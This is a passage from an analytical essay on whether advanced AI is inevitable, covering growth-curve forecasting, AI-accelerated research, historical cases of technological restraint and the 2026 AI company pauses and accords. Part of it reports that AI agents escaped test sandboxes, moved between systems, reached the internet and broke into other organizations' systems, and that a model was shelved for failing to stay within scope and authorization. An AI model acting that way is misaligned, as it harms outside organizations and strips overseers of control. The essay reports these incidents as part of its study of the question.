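L is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate, and m the time at which y reaches half of L. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so y is approximately L × e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. The curve's relative growth rate is r(1 − y/L), so at 5% of its ceiling it is still growing 95% as fast as an exponential.

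The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first roughly double every year. Two of them have a ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After four years, the curves differ by less than the error in most measurements of AI, and by far less than the range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A forecaster with only those four years of data could not tell which curve the data followed, yet by the tenth year the highest value is eleven times the lowest.

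Faced with such data, Kurzweil extends the exponential and Modis looks for the ceiling. Modis's own record shows how hard it is to predict where the ceiling will be. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and forecast that it would level off at about 72% of the population, but it later reached about 92%. He had mistaken a temporary flattening in the data for the end of growth. His error doesn't vindicate Kurzweil, since internet use did eventually level off and could never have passed 100%.

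OpenAI's perplexity figures look somewhat like Kurzweil's succession of curves. Progress in the first stage of training paused, reasoning became the main source of gains, and then the first stage began to improve again. Two such shifts at one company are a notable pattern, but they don't establish a law that a third will come in time.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from 2026, also gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown. It reports that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards success. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can easily increase the amount tenfold. Once it uses half, the amount can grow little faster than its total computing power. The post therefore predicted a slower pace in 2026 or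 2027. The pace reported in November was still tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

Others expect the opposite, because AI now helps with its own development. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and their report came out on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It also warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence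 "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

The word "naively" matters here, and outsiders can do little to replace the naive estimate with a better one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the conclusion convincing but concedes that the public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

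The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. Both could be partly right, because money also buys researchers, data and practice tasks. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a result of larger budgets, and suspect that benchmark curves can't answer the question.

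Suppose an index of AI performance rises by 10 points each time the total ever spent on AI doubles. If yearly spending doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, $4 billion and then $8 billion, the total reaches $15 billion after four years, having at least doubled every year. A graph would show the index climbing by more than 10 points a year, even though the rise depends on spending rather than time. Now suppose yearly spending stays at $8 billion. The next 10 points take almost two years, the 10 after that almost four, and the following 10 seven and a half. The graph of the first four years would look the same whether or not spending was about to stop growing.

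The trends in the Epoch index and METR's horizons therefore describe what people achieved while they kept putting more money, chips and effort into AI. They are strong evidence that this investment has made AI systems more capable so far, especially at work that a computer can check. They don't show whether investors will keep increasing it, whether the gains will extend to work that depends on judgment, or whether AI systems will take over enough of the research to keep progress going with less human effort. The leading companies never all cut back for long during the period these trends cover, so the trends also don't show how AI would develop if people decided to spend less on it or to build something else.

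## What happened when people tried to slow or redirect a technology

The trends in AI performance come from years when the leading companies kept spending more, so cases in which people deliberately held a technology back are a more direct test of whether its path is fixed. A lasting ban would contradict the claim that a technology is bound to arrive, but a ten-year delay would not.

### What counts as restraint

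AI Impacts, which Katja Grace helped to found, also collects cases of restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harm that would not have fallen directly on them. The definition covers a company that drops a profitable product because it might poison strangers, but not one that drops a product because it would lose money. For each case, the researchers record how much value the actor gave up and why.

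In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines restraint more broadly, as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, whatever the motive. He also lists long delays that nobody planned. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

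AI may have had a similar delay. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in his Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that the computing power needed to train GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI used it, but people didn't know whether it was worth doing. Barnett and his co-founders estimated a gap of only two years for GPT-4. Delays like these are evidence that timing is contingent, but they are weak evidence on whether people can hold back on purpose.

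Maas's examples of people deliberately abandoning or redirecting a technology are more useful here. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. In the early 1990s, DARPA ended its Strategic Computing Initiative and moved the money from thinking machines to more applied computing. That decision changed the course and perhaps the timing of AI research, but others continued it.

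A list of successes can't show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted how often people were tempted to pursue a technology. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which he has yet to examine closely. If all of them proved genuine, restraint would have succeeded 16% of the time given 1,000 comparable temptations, or 1.6% of the time given 10,000.

Maas thinks people are more likely to underestimate restraint than overestimate it, because they remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget machines that were never built. He also thinks later observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He is probably right about both, but anyone who looks for restraint will also make the opposite mistake and count projects that were abandoned because they were expensive or useless. For example, it is hard to say what any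 government gave up by not building a bomb too large for any sensible target.

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because researchers have a rough count of the programs. According to Maas, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 of them and abandoned most. Ten countries, counting South Africa, are known or widely believed to have built a bomb, so roughly 70% of the programs ended without one. That is an impressive record for individual governments, many of which had good reasons to want the weapon, but other governments still built it. If AGI would transform the world as soon as one developer built it, restraint by 70% of developers would do more to delay AGI than to prevent it.

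### Cloning, nuclear power and recombinant DNA

Human cloning is the best earlier example of a technology that people have so far chosen not to develop. Lovely points out that nobody has cloned a person, although it has been technically possible for more than a decade. But defenders of a fixed path point out that the payoff would be slow. Cloning therefore shows that people can leave a possible technology alone for a long time, but not that they could do so if it promised enormous profits next year.

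The record on gene editing is more mixed. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against it, and a court later sent him to prison. The rules did not stop the first attempt, but no industry followed. For a medical procedure, preventing the spread may be most of what regulators want. The same result would be much less reassuring for a technology that could cause worldwide harm on first use.

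Countries restricted nuclear power after it had been invented. Lovely attributes the heavy regulation and outright bans to fear of catastrophe. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while neighboring France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. The two countries had access to the same science and compete in the same markets, so the difference is good evidence that societies can choose different ways to supply electricity. It doesn't show that anyone could have prevented the reactor's invention. Germany also had coal, gas and wind, which fits the argument that people find it easier to give up a technology when they have a substitute.

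Biologists in the 1970s came closest to what AI companies did in 2026. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to voluntarily stop certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming them. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and they would put off the most dangerous experiments.

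Biologists observed the moratorium, which delayed their work by months rather than decades. By 1982, American patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. Asilomar also led researchers to work under containment that they might not otherwise have built. The biologists never meant to give up the technology, so its later success doesn't show that restraint failed. Restraint was also easier for them than it is for AI companies now. Most of them worked in universities and depended on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the rules by withholding money, and nobody yet had a large business to protect.

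### Uninventing the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that people could, in an important but qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, which is often said to be impossible. The argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, according to the paper's definition as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is information that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions.

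If building a bomb requires tacit knowledge, then textbooks aren't enough. If governments stopped designing weapons and the last designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to rediscover much of that knowledge.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, describes how hard the bomb was to build and to copy. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they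 took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

The Soviet delay is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears. The country had to produce plutonium while recovering from war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and even perfect skills would not have helped without the plutonium. To measure how much tacit knowledge mattered, historians would need to know whether the design or the plutonium was ready first.

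The MacKenzie–Spinardi interviews with American weapons designers are more convincing. By the 1990s, the designers were simulating explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs could not replace human judgment. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the country, and the number was falling.

An American experiment in the 1960s supports the other side. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. They succeeded on paper, but they did not have to cast plutonium or make the explosives fire at the same instant, and MacKenzie and Spinardi think much of the tacit knowledge lies in those tasks. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, though, that people willing to take short cuts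 might put together a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

Later writers have put less weight on forgetting alone. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a country's nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas about what the weapons are for. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the country dismantles more of this system. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people can abandon an idea without forgetting it, and mentions Project Orion, a plan to propel a rocket with a series of nuclear explosions. The physics of Orion is still in the archives, but nobody is building the rocket.

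Uninvention would therefore mostly delay rearmament. If the world lost its weapons designers, a country could still make bombs again, but it might need years instead of months, and other countries would have longer to notice. That delay would also make disarmament riskier for a government that fears others will cheat. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by an analyst named Ford, who warns that a former nuclear power may find it terribly hard to relearn what it once knew.

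AI would probably be harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. Training a leading model also takes tacit knowledge, which helps explain why Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars. But unlike a warhead, a finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without understanding how its makers trained it. AI agents that write and debug training code may also preserve skills that would otherwise disappear when people retire.

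### Was the 1945 bomb bound to happen?

People who think that technology can't be stopped often cite the atomic bomb. Lovely notes that Sam Altman was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, when he said in 2019 that technology "happens because it is possible". Lovely replies that the bomb of 1945 was contingent and unlikely, because the Americans built it in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who said that if the United States had not built the bomb during the war, it was unclear "when or possibly even if" anyone would have.

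The evidence is strong that the timing of the atomic bomb depended on the war. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at 1940s prices for a weapon that might not have worked, and it is hard to imagine Congress paying for that in peacetime. The race with Germany was also largely imaginary, which shows that the expectation of competition can be enough to drive people toward a technology, even when that expectation is false.

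Zelikow's doubt about whether anyone would ever have built the bomb is much harder to accept. Scientists in several countries understood by 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible. Soviet intelligence knew of the Western research by September 1941, and Britain had begun its own. Without the Manhattan Project, these governments would have had less reason to hurry and no proof that a bomb worked, but they would have had decades of Cold War, or something like it, in which to find out. Zelikow says only "possibly", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

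The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and it continued after that fear proved mistaken. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had factories, a budget, a deadline and a war with Japan to win. Persuading AI companies that their rivals are further behind than they think might therefore not slow them down either.

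Governments have since done more to limit the number of bombs than to eliminate them. Lovely reports that the world has less than 20% as many as at the 1986 peak, largely because of international agreements. That is a large change in how people use the technology, but nuclear-armed countries could reverse it.

### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading company announced a pause in response, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

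The incentive version of the inevitability claim predicts the letter's failure, but that failure showed only that a public request was not enough. The letter was a weak test of the claim because most of the signatories had no control over a training run, and the letter provided no way to check who was complying.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced its safety policy with one that dropped the pledge. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is some of the clearest evidence for the incentive version, since a company founded to be cautious made pausing depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was.

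Within months, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work, though no pledge or law required them to. Their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems.

| Company | What stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced August 18 | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on August 18, started August 28 | At least ten days |
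| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Announced August 31 | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |

The August dates come partly from the companies' posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August. It also quotes Altman, who said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

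The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported that the large training run on hold would produce GPT-6 Astra. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, only six days after the run started, so the run was probably for a later model. OpenAI had also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) added that businesses would get the model before everyone else so that they could fix their own weaknesses.

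OpenAI ended its September pause after using its own agents to attack its research systems and fixing the weaknesses they found. According to the company's account, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI then resumed training without internet access and intends to keep access blocked until it judges its safeguards adequate.

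In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company had planned to release it in October. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. OpenAI said the replacement was the first model it had released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), which means the company considered it more dangerous in that respect than anything it had released before.

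### Chosen or forced?

These events support two opposite readings. One is that the companies stopped when they decided to, so their path is a matter of choice. The other is that they resumed training within weeks because their rivals had not stopped, so competition still determines their path.

The first reading is right about timing and route. OpenAI interrupted its most valuable work twice and afterward trained models differently. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. If technology developed entirely by its own logic, managers could not delay or redirect the work in these ways.

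The permanent changes may matter more than the pauses. The two interruptions with a known length add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. But OpenAI said in August that a new system for monitoring its models would need 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of the company's work and its supply of chips were fixed, it would do only about ten months' work in a year. OpenAI can buy more chips, so the delay is probably shorter.

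The quick restarts do not prove competitive pressure, though the second reading treats them as proof. An airline that grounds a faulty plane and flies it again after repairs has not necessarily given in to its rivals. OpenAI paused to fix specific weaknesses, as the biologists had before Asilomar, and said that it had fixed them. Restarting before it met its own conditions would be stronger evidence of pressure, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did, since OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and decided when it had passed.

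OpenAI does not seem to have lost its place among the leaders by pausing, though it had rivals to worry about. GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, was level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index and, according to Zvi, only three points behind on another. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the company with Meta, but Meta has since said that it delayed a model of its own.

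A delay of several weeks was therefore possible despite competition, and nobody has tested how much longer a delay could be. A company 90 days ahead of its nearest rival could pause for 11 days eight times and still be ahead, if the rival kept going at the same speed. The incentive version of the claim is compatible with a two-week pause, and only restraint lasting years would be strong evidence against it.

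None of the pauses changed the goal of development, and neither company said it wanted to change that goal. OpenAI presented its delays as a way to "safely move forward".

### Petitions, accords and talks

Holding back for years would probably require an agreement. By mid-August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of technology companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, according to The Straits Times. Their request was more practical than the 2023 letter's, since a government can require every domestic company to slow down at once, so that none has to go first. Some signatories would also be hard for their employers to replace, though signing a petition is much easier than resigning.

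The government's response was much milder. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. If the companies comply, the accord will affect how they build AI, but it was not designed to slow them down.

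Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that the two governments used different names for the talks. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and arms control agreements have sometimes grown out of this kind of contact. But it doesn't limit what either country may build, so it does not yet answer the objection that China would carry on if American companies stopped.

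Amodei proposed legal speed limits in November, and Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on a cap on intelligence. Both would go further than any of these arrangements and, if they lasted, would test the incentive version of the claim far better than the pauses did.

### Is AI harder to restrain than cloning?

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas identifies several features that seem to have helped people give up technologies in the past:

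- The technology would take a long time to build, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way.
- A single institution controlled it.
- The public found it repellent.

Human cloning has the first and third of these features. AI lacks the first almost completely, because companies can sell each model while they work on the next one. Several companies and at least two governments are pursuing AI, so no single institution can stop it. Public opinion is less clear. Lovely reports that large majorities of Americans have told pollsters they don't want superhuman AI, but millions of people use chatbots every day, and cloning never had a comparable group of customers.

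AI is easier to restrain than cloning in one important respect, because training a leading model takes an enormous data center full of chips from very few suppliers, whereas a cloning laboratory could fit into a clinic. Lovely argues that governments could make cloud companies block training runs that break the rules, and could set the threshold high enough to affect only developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

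Such a threshold would not work forever. Suppose better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12.5 million in three years and $3 million in five, so more people could train one without crossing the threshold. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would mean inspecting more developers, or accept that it had only delayed the spread of such models by a few years. Limits on chips are therefore better suited to changing when AI reaches a given level of ability than whether it does.

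People also have a reason to hold back when their own invention might harm them. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that AI development is unlike a conventional arms race, in which one side can pull ahead and win, because the winner may be the AI itself.

Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Suppose two companies each gain 6 if both hold back. If one races alone, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both race, each can expect 5. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other company does. Now add a 10% chance that any race ends in a disaster that costs each company 100 and wipes out its gains. A company that races alone can expect

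0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

so if it trusts its rival to hold back, it should hold back too and collect 6. But if the rival is racing anyway, holding back is worth −10 and racing is worth

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5

so it should race. With these payoffs, mutual restraint can last once both companies put the chance of disaster above about 3.6%, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

This gives AI companies a motive that is missing from the cases AI Impacts collects, where people gave up something valuable to protect others. The motive works only if the companies believe in the danger. An executive who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% will still want to race, even if inspectors watch the data centers carefully.
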